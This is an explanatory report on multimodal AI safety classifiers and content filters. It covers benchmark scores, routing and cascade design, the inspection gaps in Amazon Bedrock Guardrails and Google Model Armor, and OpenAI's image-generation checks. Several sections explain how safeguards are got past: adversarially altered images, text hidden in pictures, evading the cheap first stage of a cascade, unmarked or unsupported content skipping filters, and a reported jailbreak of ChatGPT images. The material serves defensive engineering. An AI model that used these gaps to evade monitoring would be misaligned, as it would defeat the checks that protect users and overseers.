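The table shows average F1 scores, in percent, from two research groups. Each group tested its own model alongside the others and ranked its own first, so the scores for other developers' models are more independent evidence. Google's first ShieldGemma models (2024) classify text, and ShieldGemma 2 (2025) classifies images.

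| Model | SafeAtlas-VL, 7 image-and-text tests | SingGuard, 8 image-and-text tests | SingGuard, 6 image-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | not tested | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 73.6 | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| LLaVAShield | 68.6 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 79.7 | not tested | not tested |
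| SingGuard-8B | not tested | 90.9 | 91.0 |

GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its training set has 123,000 examples, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which introduces a successor that also handles video and audio.

LLaVAShield's average is 20 points higher in one study than in the other, mainly because of the choice of tests. Two of SingGuard's eight tests come from a dataset that LLaVAShield's own developers built, and it scores above 96 on both. Two others, VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench, contain only harmful requests, so precision is always 100% and recall follows from F1 alone:

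recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

Llama Guard 4's F1 of 11.6 on VLSBench implies a recall of about 6%, and ShieldGemma 2's F1 of 62.9 implies about 46%. F1 can make a classifier look better than it is. In NVIDIA's results on MM-SafetyBench, Nemotron 3.5 missed 45% of the harmful requests and still had an F1 of 71.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, avoid much of this by reporting recall and false alarms separately for 15 models. The table shows six of them, with all figures in percent. The first two columns give recall on SIUO, a test set of pairs whose text and image are each safe alone, and on harmful text disguised in pictures (MML). The other three give false positive rates on ordinary picture questions, harmless pictures with wording typical of attacks, and blank images.

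| Model | Safe halves, harmful pair | Disguised text | Ordinary questions | Attack-like wording | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 93 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58 | 95 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73 | 67 | 21 | 74 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MultiGuard | 51 | 100 | 0 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69 | 1 | 93 | 79 | 99 |

The 15 models averaged only 39% recall on the first column. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B reached 69%, but it also flagged 99% of blank images, so its recall is not good evidence that it can recognize unsafe requests. MultiGuard caught every disguised request, but its false alarms on blank images suggest that it relies partly on something other than the content. The two general-purpose models at the top of the table had the best balance, although neither was trained specifically as a safety classifier.

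The type of input also affects recall. In a separate Omni-UBench test, recall averaged 86% for text alone, 89% for images and 90% for audio, but 42% for video.

### Routing a request, step by step

The procedure below works with any of these classifiers.

1. Detect the modalities. The router lists every part of the request and looks inside files instead of trusting their names, since a PDF can contain photographs and a video usually has a soundtrack.

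2. Select the checks. Typed text on its own goes to a text classifier, an image with text to a joint classifier, and a recording to a check built for audio. The router also has to know which parts each classifier reads. In the tests for *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), the text classifier Qwen3Guard received only the words of requests that included pictures, and Nemotron 3.5 and SingGuard received only the words of requests that included video. A "safe" verdict in that arrangement covers the words alone. The router should mark everything else as unchecked and refuse it if the service fails closed.

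3. Run the checks in parallel or in sequence. Suppose three checks take 50, 100 and 300 milliseconds. In parallel the user waits 300 milliseconds, and the operator pays for all three every time. In sequence the wait can reach 450 milliseconds, but a clear violation at the first check saves the cost of the others. The operator can also start the main model immediately and hold its answer until the verdicts arrive, which hides the delay but wastes the work on requests it then blocks.

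4. Combine the verdicts. Usually the strictest verdict wins. This adds up false alarms: if three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests, together they flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but three checks with 90% recall would then catch only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the bad requests. Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the true figures would lie closer to those of a single check.

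5. Act on the result. The router allows the request, blocks it, adds a warning to the prompt, or sends it to a stricter model. Blocking suits clear and serious violations. A warning suits doubtful cases and costs almost nothing. One baseline in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) simply adds "DO NOT include harmful content in your response" to every query. A warning depends on the main model obeying it, however. A stricter model usually costs more to run but does not rely on a warning.

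6. Check the reply. The same classifier can often do this. Meta points out that an input check stops harmful requests early, while an output check gives the main model a chance to answer a risky request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did, but they also caused more refusals.

### Two implementations

NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data* is a tutorial for NeMo Guardrails, software that places checks around a model. The operator writes a configuration that names a judge model and gives it 13 categories of unsafe content. The software sends every request to the judge before it reaches the main model. The judge must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any categories on the second. If the verdict is unsafe, the software returns a fixed refusal and marks the reply as stopped by a content filter.

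The tutorial tries the configuration on two requests. A street photo with a question about its traffic signs gets an answer. A photo of someone stealing a car stereo, with a question about how to break into a car like the one shown, gets the refusal. This confirms that the software is connected correctly, but it does not test whether the classifier judges the image and text together, because a text classifier could have caught the second question without the photo. Asking the same question about photos of fresh and spoiled food would be a better test.

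The tutorial also uses Llama 3.2 90B Vision as both judge and main model. This makes the tutorial easy to follow, but a picture that misleads the main model will probably mislead the judge too, and a judge that large adds a lot of computation to every request.

*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) adds more possible actions. Its classifier, a general model such as GPT-5-mini, sorts each combination of text and image into one or more of 45 categories. Each category has a severity, an action and written guidance. The action is to block the request, forward it, or reframe it by steering the answer toward safe educational content. The guidance for hacking, for example, lets the main model explain general security practices but not write attack code. If a request falls under both hate speech (block) and misinformation (reframe), SHIELD blocks it.

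SHIELD then puts the guidance and the action before the user's request and sends everything to the main model. Even a block is therefore only an instruction to refuse, which the main model may not follow. Ren and colleagues tested five older open models on 500 harmful requests, counting harmful answers and, separately, meaningless ones that neither refused nor complied. The table shows the percentage of each without and with SHIELD.

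| Model | Harmful answers | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 → 56 | 17 → 16 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71 → 52 | 9 → 9 |
| Qwen2 | 57 → 60 | 12 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 63 → 61 | 12 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6 → 12 | 73 → 36 |

Harmful answers rose for Qwen2 and doubled for Llama 3.2 Vision in Ren and colleagues' table, although they conclude that SHIELD consistently lowers both rates. The share of clear refusals rose for every model, including from 21% to 52% for Llama. Llama's harmful answers may have increased because the extra instructions helped it follow requests that it had previously failed to follow, including some it should have refused.

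An operator who copies SHIELD should stop blocked requests in software before they reach the model. The classifier has already classified the request by then, so forwarding it only adds a chance of failure.

### A cascade, worked through

A large classifier costs too much to run on every image, so a cascade runs it only on the images that a cheaper classifier flags. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. The first classifier has 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The second has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate on the images flagged by the first.

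| | Bad images | Harmless images | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by stage one | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 931 | about 500 | 65% |

Stage one flags 50,930 images. The cascade raises precision from 1.9% to 65%. Recall falls from 98% to 93.1% because each stage misses some bad images.

If stage one costs one unit per image and stage two costs 20, the total is:

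1,000,000 × 1 + 50,930 × 20 = 2,018,600 units

That is about 2 units per image, compared with 20 for running stage two on everything. Running stage two alone on every image would catch 950 bad ones, 19 more than the cascade, but it would also raise 9,990 false alarms, about 9,500 more.

The difference in compute time can be much larger than 20 to 1. Zhang and colleagues timed a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B at 0.234 milliseconds per request, against 95.82 for a separate safety pass through the whole model. The probe is fast because it reads vectors the main model has to compute anyway. If it sent the same 5% of requests to the full pass, the average check would take about 5 milliseconds.

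SingGuard can run a cascade inside a single model. It first produces only "safe" or "unsafe", and stops if the probability of that word, relative to the other, is above a threshold. Otherwise it goes through the rules one by one before giving a final verdict. Longer reasoning is not always more accurate, though. When NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on custom policies, reasoning raised its score on a game development policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it on a film production policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

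### Where the assumed rates break down

The rates in the example are assumptions, and published results suggest several ways they could be wrong.

The 1% false positive rate at stage two is probably too optimistic. Stage two receives only the harmless images that stage one wrongly flagged, which are likely to be harder than average to classify. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, there would be 4,995 false alarms and precision would fall from 65% to 16%. With Llama Guard 4's published single-image rates at stage two, the cascade would catch about 400 of the 1,000 bad images and raise about 4,500 false alarms.

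The false positive rate also depends on what people upload. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of harmless material and measured false positive rates of 3% on exam questions with pictures, 6% on scanned documents and 0.1% on science diagrams. With these rates at stage one and the same recall as in the example, about 2,000 to 61,000 images per million would go to stage two.

A first stage that uses little compute may fail on unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes had lower recall on images unlike those in training. When they trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the probes no longer reliably rank harmful images above harmless ones.

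Precision also falls when bad images are rarer. If 10 images per million were bad instead of 1,000, fewer than 2% of the cascade's flags would be correct.

Operators can measure false alarms by reviewing flagged images, but missed images are much harder to find. In the example, stage one lets 949,070 images through, and only 20 of them are bad. Sending a random 1% of those to stage two would find a bad image in about one sample out of five. Inserting known bad images into the traffic and counting how many the cascade catches is more practical. For sexual images of children, operators face the legal limits on testing that xAI cited in the Dutch case.

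### Altered images

Attackers can alter an image so that a classifier gives the wrong verdict. Some alterations change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others put harmful words into the picture, or split a request between the picture and the text. Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to such attacks, and that planted instructions could change its behavior. In the Omni-UBench results above, average recall was 89% on harmful requests that users typed plainly, but 43% on disguised text in images.

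An attacker can defeat a cascade by getting an image past stage one, the classifier that uses the least compute, because the image then never reaches stage two. The system's recall therefore can't exceed that of stage one. An operator can lower the stage-one threshold for new accounts, or for accounts with several earlier flags, though this sends more images to stage two and uses more compute.

Resizing can have a similar effect without any attacker. Nemotron 3.5 shrinks large pictures to 896×896 pixels, less than a quarter of the pixels that recent Claude models can receive, so it may miss small print that Claude can read. Cutting large pictures into overlapping tiles and checking each one would help, but take more computation.

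Ren and colleagues list several defences that clean the image before the main model receives it, including smoothing pixel noise, masking irrelevant parts, converting the image to text, and comparing its meaning with that of the accompanying text. Wei and colleagues object that input defences often make the model less useful or need a lot of extra computation. Replacing images with captions gave mixed results on VLSBench. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), it did not improve the safety of two models and improved a third by less than five points.

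Developers can also train the classifier on attacks. Omni-UBench did this with Qwen3-Omni-30B, and the model's attack detection score rose by 21 points. Its reliability score, which measures how rarely it flags harmless material, fell by 12 points. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, a smaller model, attack detection rose by 48 points and reliability fell by 31.

Using classifiers from different developers may be more promising, since an alteration that misleads one will not necessarily mislead another. SafeAtlas-VL ran three existing classifiers (Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4) on the same requests and replies, and they often disagreed. It used this disagreement to sort items into five levels, and the share that was truly unsafe rose steadily from one level to the next. An operator could also use disagreement to route requests, blocking those that all the classifiers call unsafe and sending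 those on which they differ to a stricter model or a person. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so its "safe" verdict should not count against the others when the danger is in the picture.

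## Image filters in cloud services: Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor

An operator that does not want to run its own safety classifiers can rent a managed filter from a cloud provider, which runs the classifiers while the operator chooses the categories of harm and how strict to be. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its service for renting language models, and Google sells Model Armor. Both can inspect images, but images can still reach the model uninspected when either one is switched on.

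### Where the filter sits

An operator can name a guardrail in its request to the model, and the cloud service runs the input check, the model and the output check in turn. If the guardrail finds a violation, the user receives a message that the operator wrote in advance.

The application can also send content directly to the filter and receive a verdict, but it then has to do the blocking itself. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor detects violations but does not block them when an application calls it this way. Bedrock's function for direct calls, ApplyGuardrail, also works for models that run outside Amazon's cloud.

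Amazon added another function of this kind in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), it returns severity and confidence scores, which the application can use to block, retry or log each step of an agent's work. The announcement does not mention images, so the function may not screen them.

### What a Bedrock guardrail inspects

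AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (such as help with crime or fraud) and prompt attacks (including jailbreaks and prompt injection). For each category, the operator sets a filter strength and a list of modalities separately for inputs and outputs. The filters apply to text by default, and to images only if the operator adds them.

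Because each category has its own lists, a guardrail can screen images for some harms and not others. Amazon's sample configuration screens images for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, but only text for misconduct and prompt attacks. A guardrail copied from it won't check images for planted instructions.

Each category has one filter strength, which applies to both text and images. An operator who wants to filter images more strictly could create one guardrail for text only and another for images only, then call each directly.

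The names of the strengths are easy to misread. As AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, a higher strength blocks more. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the levels refer to how confident the classifier must be, so "High" blocks the least:

| What the filter flags | Bedrock setting | Model Armor setting |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-confidence violations | Low | High |
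| High and medium confidence | Medium | Medium and above |
| High, medium and low confidence | High | Low and above |

A team that moves between the two services and keeps the "High" setting would go from the strictest filtering to the most permissive, or the reverse.

Bedrock's image filter is generally available in four regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. Eight others, including Ireland and London, have a preview that covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence, so a company in the London region cannot use it to screen images for misconduct or prompt attacks.

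The filter also evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image. If a user photographs a 400-word letter, the filter doesn't check the last 300 words.

### Parts of a request that Bedrock skips

Even with image filtering on, a guardrail applied in-line through Converse, Bedrock's chat API, does not evaluate the results that tools return to the model (AWS, *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*). If a tool fetches a picture from the web, the application has to check it separately.

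Developers can also mark the parts of a message that the guardrail should assess, for example to avoid rechecking old messages. Once they mark anything, the content filters skip everything unmarked, so marking only the typed question would exclude an attached photo without changing any image setting.

Developers can notice this through Bedrock's trace, an optional record of what the guardrail did, which reports how much content the guardrail covered. In Amazon's example, the guardrail covered 39 of 72 characters because the developer had left a 33-character instruction unmarked. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* describes a similar count for images, which an application can compare with the number of images it sent.

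### What Model Armor inspects

Model Armor began screening images on 25 June 2026 as a preview, an early release for testing. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* listed no general release as of 28 September. Image screening works only in the "us" and "eu" multi-regions. It does not work in us-central1, a single region that appears in the code samples in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*.

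Google's products also differ in what they pass to Model Armor:

| Route | Text | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call from the application | Yes | Text only | Yes, in "us" and "eu" |
| Gemini Enterprise | Yes | Text only | No |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Yes | No | No |
| Agent Gateway, Apigee and Service Extensions | Yes | No | No |

No route screens pictures inside documents. On the Agent Platform, which also fails open, Model Armor covers only answers that do not stream.

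Bifrost, a third-party gateway similar to LiteLLM, can send each image to Model Armor as a separate request, but only if the operator turns on the images_enabled setting. It never sends PDFs or other files to Model Armor. To scan images, an operator using Bifrost therefore needs the right region, a template (Model Armor's set of filters) that covers images, and the gateway setting. LiteLLM lets images through unscanned, as described earlier.

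Other cloud providers have different limits. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes an image check that accepts a format the other two do not:

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | PNG, JPEG | PNG, JPEG, BMP | PNG, JPEG, WebP |
| Largest image | 4 MB, 8,000 × 8,000 pixels | 4 MB | 170 megapixels |
| Images per request | 20 | 1 | 5 |
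| Text and image in one request | Yes | No | Yes |

These limits change often, so operators should check them before each release. None of the three image checks covers audio or video, so a voice or video feature needs a separate control.

### One company, four messages

Suppose a travel insurer turns on a filter for its claims assistant. One customer types a question, a second uploads a PNG photo of a damaged suitcase, a third uploads a similar photo as a WebP file, and a fourth attaches a PDF police report that contains a photo. The table shows what the filter inspects before the model answers.

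| Message | Bedrock, default settings | Bedrock, images on | Model Armor on the Agent Platform | Model Armor, direct call in "eu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | Inspected | Inspected | Inspected | Inspected |
| PNG photo | Not inspected | Inspected | Not inspected | Inspected if sent alone |
| WebP photo | Not inspected | Format not supported | Not inspected | Format not supported |
| PDF text | Unclear | Unclear | Not inspected | Inspected |
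| Photo in the PDF | Not inspected | Unclear | Not inspected | Not inspected |

With Bedrock's default settings, the insurer's dashboard would show a working guardrail while three customers' photos reached the model unfiltered. Claude accepts WebP images, which the filter cannot process.

The PDF entries for Bedrock are unclear because Amazon's documentation does not establish whether the guardrail inspects PDFs. AWS's *ContentBlock* allows documents in a chat message and says that the guardrail assesses "the entire message" unless the developer marks parts of it. But Amazon's list of evaluated fields includes only text and marked content. AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* shows that the direct function has no document type. The insurer should treat PDFs as uninspected until a test shows otherwise.

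### Settings that make each service fail closed

In Bedrock, the insurer should turn on image filtering for all six categories, on both inputs and outputs, in a region that supports them all. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* explains that an access rule can make Bedrock reject any model call that lacks the required guardrail. The rule works the same way whether or not the guardrail screens images, so someone still has to check the modality lists. For streamed answers, the operator should choose the mode that finishes the check before releasing text, because the other mode starts the answer while the check is still running.

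The application should convert every image to PNG or JPEG and send the same copy to the filter and the model. It should block the request if the conversion fails, the filter returns an error, or the trace shows fewer images than the application sent. The trace arrives with the model's answer, so an application that finds an image missing from it has to withhold that answer. Calling ApplyGuardrail before the model lets the application block the request before the model answers.

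To check a PDF, the application can convert each page to an image and send these through the image filter. A 30-page report needs two requests, because each request can hold at most 20 images. Sending all 30 pages within one second would also exceed the default limit of 25 images a second, which operators cannot raise. Most pages of a report contain more than 100 words, so the application must extract the text and check it separately.

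The main risk with Model Armor is misreading its results. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* describes one field that records whether any filter found a violation and another that records whether the filters ran, with the values SUCCESS, PARTIAL and FAILURE. An image sent to an unsupported region produces FAILURE and no violation, because the filter did not run. An application that blocks only on violations would let that image through. To fail closed, the application must require both SUCCESS and no violation for every item.

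The application also has to split each message into separate requests. For the police report, this means the typed question, the PDF and every page as an image. If the report has 30 pages, that comes to 32 requests, plus one for the answer. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 requests a minute, enough for about 36 such exchanges:

1,200 ÷ 33 ≈ 36

Beyond that quota, Google returns an error, and the application has to retry or block. An insurer that expects many long documents would need a higher quota or a limit on pages.

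Two optional settings can let unsafe content past Model Armor. Its "inspect only" mode logs violations without blocking them. Google recommends starting in this mode to measure how much a policy would block, but the filter blocks nothing until the operator switches modes. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a fail_open option for its Model Armor component. According to its reference, setting this to true "allows unsafe prompts to pass through", which suggests that it lets through prompts Model Armor has flagged as well as those it could not check.

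### When text and image arrive separately

Google Cloud's *DataItem* specifies that each item an application submits to Model Armor holds either text or a file. In the earlier example, Model Armor receives the photo of two cleaning products in one request and the question "What happens if I mix these?" in another. Each is harmless alone, and Model Armor keeps no history between requests, so it cannot connect them. A stricter threshold would not help, because the danger comes from the combination of the photo and the question.

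Operators can recover part of the meaning with Model Armor's sensitive-data filter, which can return the text it extracts from an image. An application could add the words on the two labels to the typed question and submit them together as text. This would not work for the photo of spoiled food, which contains no words. Images without words need a classifier that receives the image and the question together, like the joint classifiers described earlier.

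Bedrock and Oracle accept text and images in one request, which allows them to judge the two together but does not guarantee that they do. Amazon says its filter covers content that combines text and images. In its demonstration, the guardrail blocked a diagram of methods for bypassing network security and an accompanying question about how to implement them, but the diagram alone might have been enough to trigger the block. A better test would pair the diagram with a harmless question, and the question with a harmless diagram, to see whether the decision changes. Oracle's result lists which modalities contributed to the score, but if it lists both, each could have been harmful alone.

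### Amazon's 88% figure

Amazon says its filters help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). On its news blog, it instead describes detection "with up to 88% accuracy". Neither announcement specifies a test set, filter strength or false positive rate, and "up to" suggests that 88% is the best of several results.

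The two wordings also describe different measures. Suppose customers upload 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that blocks 88% of harmful images has a recall of 88% and misses 12 of them. A filter with an accuracy of 88% gives the wrong verdict on 1,200 of the 10,000 images, which could include all 100 harmful ones. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate here.

The figure therefore doesn't help much in predicting how many bad images will get through a particular product. The insurer could test a guardrail on a few thousand real claims photos and a set of known violations, using Bedrock's monitor mode, which reports what the guardrail would have blocked. It could then calculate recall and the false positive rate for its own settings.

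## ChatGPT Images: checking pictures before and after generation

Amazon and Google sell image filters that developers can use with many different models. OpenAI builds its own checks for ChatGPT Images, the image generator and editor inside ChatGPT, and publishes some of the test results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API. At that volume, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of requests would stop about 40 million images a week.

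OpenAI has used text and image classifiers to check the inputs and outputs of its image generator since launching the GPT-4o version in March 2025. It later retrained its main safety model and expanded its monitoring. That first version could already take a photo as input and transform it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

### An edit request from upload to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and types, "Show him being arrested outside our office." The photo is ordinary, and the sentence would be harmless if it referred to a cartoon character, but together they could produce a fake picture that harms a real person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes most of the checks applied to such a request.

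1. Screen the upload for child sexual abuse. OpenAI compares uploads with known abuse images and runs a classifier to find new ones.

2. Check the request. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks a policy, ChatGPT refuses it.

3. Check what goes into the generator. A monitor examines all the text and images on their way to the generator, and blocks generation if any of them breaks a policy. The monitor is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to judge both pictures and the intent behind a prompt.

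4. Judge the photo and the request together. This is the check most likely to stop the fake arrest.

5. Check the finished picture. The same monitor examines the output before the user receives it, and can still withhold it.

6. Review accounts later. Automated systems and human reviewers look for repeated misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. The system card describes this step in most detail for biological risks.

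OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the request check as a set of text classifiers. By September, OpenAI was instead using a language model with written safety prompts, which lets it change a rule by editing the prompt, as with the newer open classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company first developed a similar approach for internal use and considers it well suited to cases where label quality matters more than speed.

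Pictures that pass every check carry origin metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI added to make the labelling more resilient. These marks do not stop harmful pictures, but they can help people find out that a picture is artificial.

### How much each layer catches

The April system card shows how much the checks overlap. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the pictures, and tested which ones each check would have caught. A grader model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether it broke policy.

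OpenAI tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which ChatGPT reasons and can search the web before generating an image. Thinking mode initially produced so few forbidden images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a larger sample.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
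| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Of these, missed by both | 3.9% (27) | 12.5% (58) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode, the checks missed three times as large a share of unsafe images as they did without thinking, but almost the same share of all prompts ended in an unsafe image. OpenAI explains that the thinking model often turns a harmful request into a safe image, so the checks have far fewer unsafe ones to catch. The requests that still produced unsafe images in thinking mode were probably better disguised, which would explain why the prompt check did so much worse on them.

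In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 forbidden images that the image check missed. Without the prompt check, 87 of the 685 would have got through instead of 27.

The figures also show whether the two layers make the same mistakes. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the forbidden images and the image check missed 12.7%. If these mistakes were unrelated, both checks would miss:

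22.8% × 12.7% ≈ 2.9%

The actual figure was 3.9%. For thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.1%, and the actual figure was 12.5%. The two layers therefore fail on largely different requests, which is a good reason to run both.

### The September evaluation

OpenAI tested the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Each prompt resulted in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have received. The first three rows of the table give OpenAI's results as percentages of all prompts, and the last row is calculated from them.

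| | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Blocked | 21.9 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| Unsafe shown ÷ (blocked + unsafe shown) | 4.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Measured against all prompts, Flare did better than Images 2.0. On the last row, which estimates how much harmful material gets past the checks, Flare did slightly worse. The measures disagree because the number of unsafe pictures shown depends both on how often a request leads toward an unsafe picture and on how often the checks then miss it:

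- Flare: 20.6% of prompts × 6.8% missed ≈ 1.4% shown
- Images 2.0: 24.7% of prompts × 6.6% missed ≈ 1.6% shown

Flare's improvement therefore comes from producing more safe pictures, while the checks missed about the same share of the rest. Sunburst improved on both.

A user who wants to know how likely an adversarial prompt is to succeed should look at the share of all prompts. An engineer deciding whether the checks need work should look at the last row, but cannot rely on it fully, because OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whenever the checks stopped it and no image appeared. Some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures. If a quarter of the prompts blocked on Flare would have done so, the true share missed would be nearer 9%:

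1.41 ÷ (0.75 × 19.2 + 1.41) ≈ 8.9%

The April method avoided this problem because every prompt produced a picture for the grader to judge. However, neither 2026 card measures how often the checks block ordinary requests, whereas the OpenAI (2025) addendum for GPT-4o scored both unsafe results and excessive refusals.

The differences in unsafe pictures shown are also too small to rule out chance. OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52% for Sunburst and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit one and four unsafe pictures out of 193 prompts. If Sunburst's one failure was also among the four, the models differed on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. The chance of a split at least that lopsided between equally safe models is:

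2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

At OpenAI's significance threshold of 0.05, the increase in safe pictures was significant for both new models, but no difference in unsafe pictures shown was significant. The evidence that Images 2.5 turned more adversarial prompts into harmless pictures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it let fewer unsafe pictures through.

Results also differ widely between categories, which the overall figures don't show. The table gives Sunburst's results in percent for five of the nine categories, again with the last column calculated.

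| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe shown | Unsafe shown ÷ (blocked + unsafe shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 6.2 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 21.9 |

For wrongdoing, more than a fifth of the prompts that did not end in a safe picture ended in an unsafe one, although this figure is probably based on only 7 images. Images 2.0 did slightly better in this category, with 2.45% of prompts ending in an unsafe picture, but the difference was not significant either. Wrongdoing is probably harder for a monitor to recognise than nudity, because nudity is usually visible in the picture itself, whereas a picture that helps someone commit fraud may look like an ordinary document.

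### Why outside tests can point the other way

White Circle, a company that tests AI systems, reached a less favourable result in October 2026. Newer image models from OpenAI and Google did worse in its test than their predecessors. Both findings can be true, partly because OpenAI's figures do not firmly establish that the newer models show fewer unsafe pictures.

Test results also depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI designed its own test set, and a company naturally fixes the weaknesses its own tests reveal, so a different set can expose others. In June 2026, researchers at the British security company Mindgard found that an innocent-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic violent and sexualised images, and that variations still worked after OpenAI added safeguards, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. A check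 on such a request has little to flag, so blocking the image depends on the check of the finished picture.

Better image models can also score worse on safety even if they refuse just as many requests. A grader may count an older model's garbled or unconvincing picture as harmless, while a newer model that follows the same instructions accurately produces one that breaks the policy. OpenAI warns that greater realism allows more convincing deepfakes. Azulay and colleagues similarly suggested that attacks may fail because models misread images.

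Finally, an outside tester using the API may not face the same checks as someone using ChatGPT, because developers can choose a lower moderation setting for OpenAI's image models in the API. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the API blocked an apparently harmless scene of two women in leotards leading an aerobics class, even on the low setting. The error message listed the output stage and the category "sexual". The user says that ChatGPT always accepted the same kind of request. It is unclear from one complaint how common this is, but it does show that API tests may not predict what ChatGPT does.

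### Dangerous knowledge written inside a picture

Image models used to garble written words, but Images 2.0 can draw dense text and accurate infographics. A picture could therefore contain instructions that a text model would refuse to write, and a text classifier would miss them.

In April, OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and, in a limited number of cases, judged them accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore decided to apply the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks.

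OpenAI adapted its language model tests for Images 2.5 by having the model draw a picture that showed its work and a final answer, then grading only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High level for biology or cybersecurity. In April, OpenAI had not considered cybersecurity a meaningful risk because an image model cannot write and run code, but by September it was testing for cybersecurity knowledge.

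The September result is compatible with the expert's finding, since a model can fail most of a set of difficult questions and still draw an accurate diagram of something dangerous. The test also mainly measures the image model's own knowledge, but in thinking mode Images 2.0 can search the web and reason before drawing, so some of the knowledge in a picture could come from elsewhere. For both reasons, OpenAI's decision to keep the High safeguards as a precaution seems sensible.

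The biological policy for images is a variant of the one for text. The monitor applies it to pictures that users upload for editing and to every finished picture, and generation stops if any picture violates the policy. OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings to review accounts, so it can connect a suspicious picture with suspicious text conversations.

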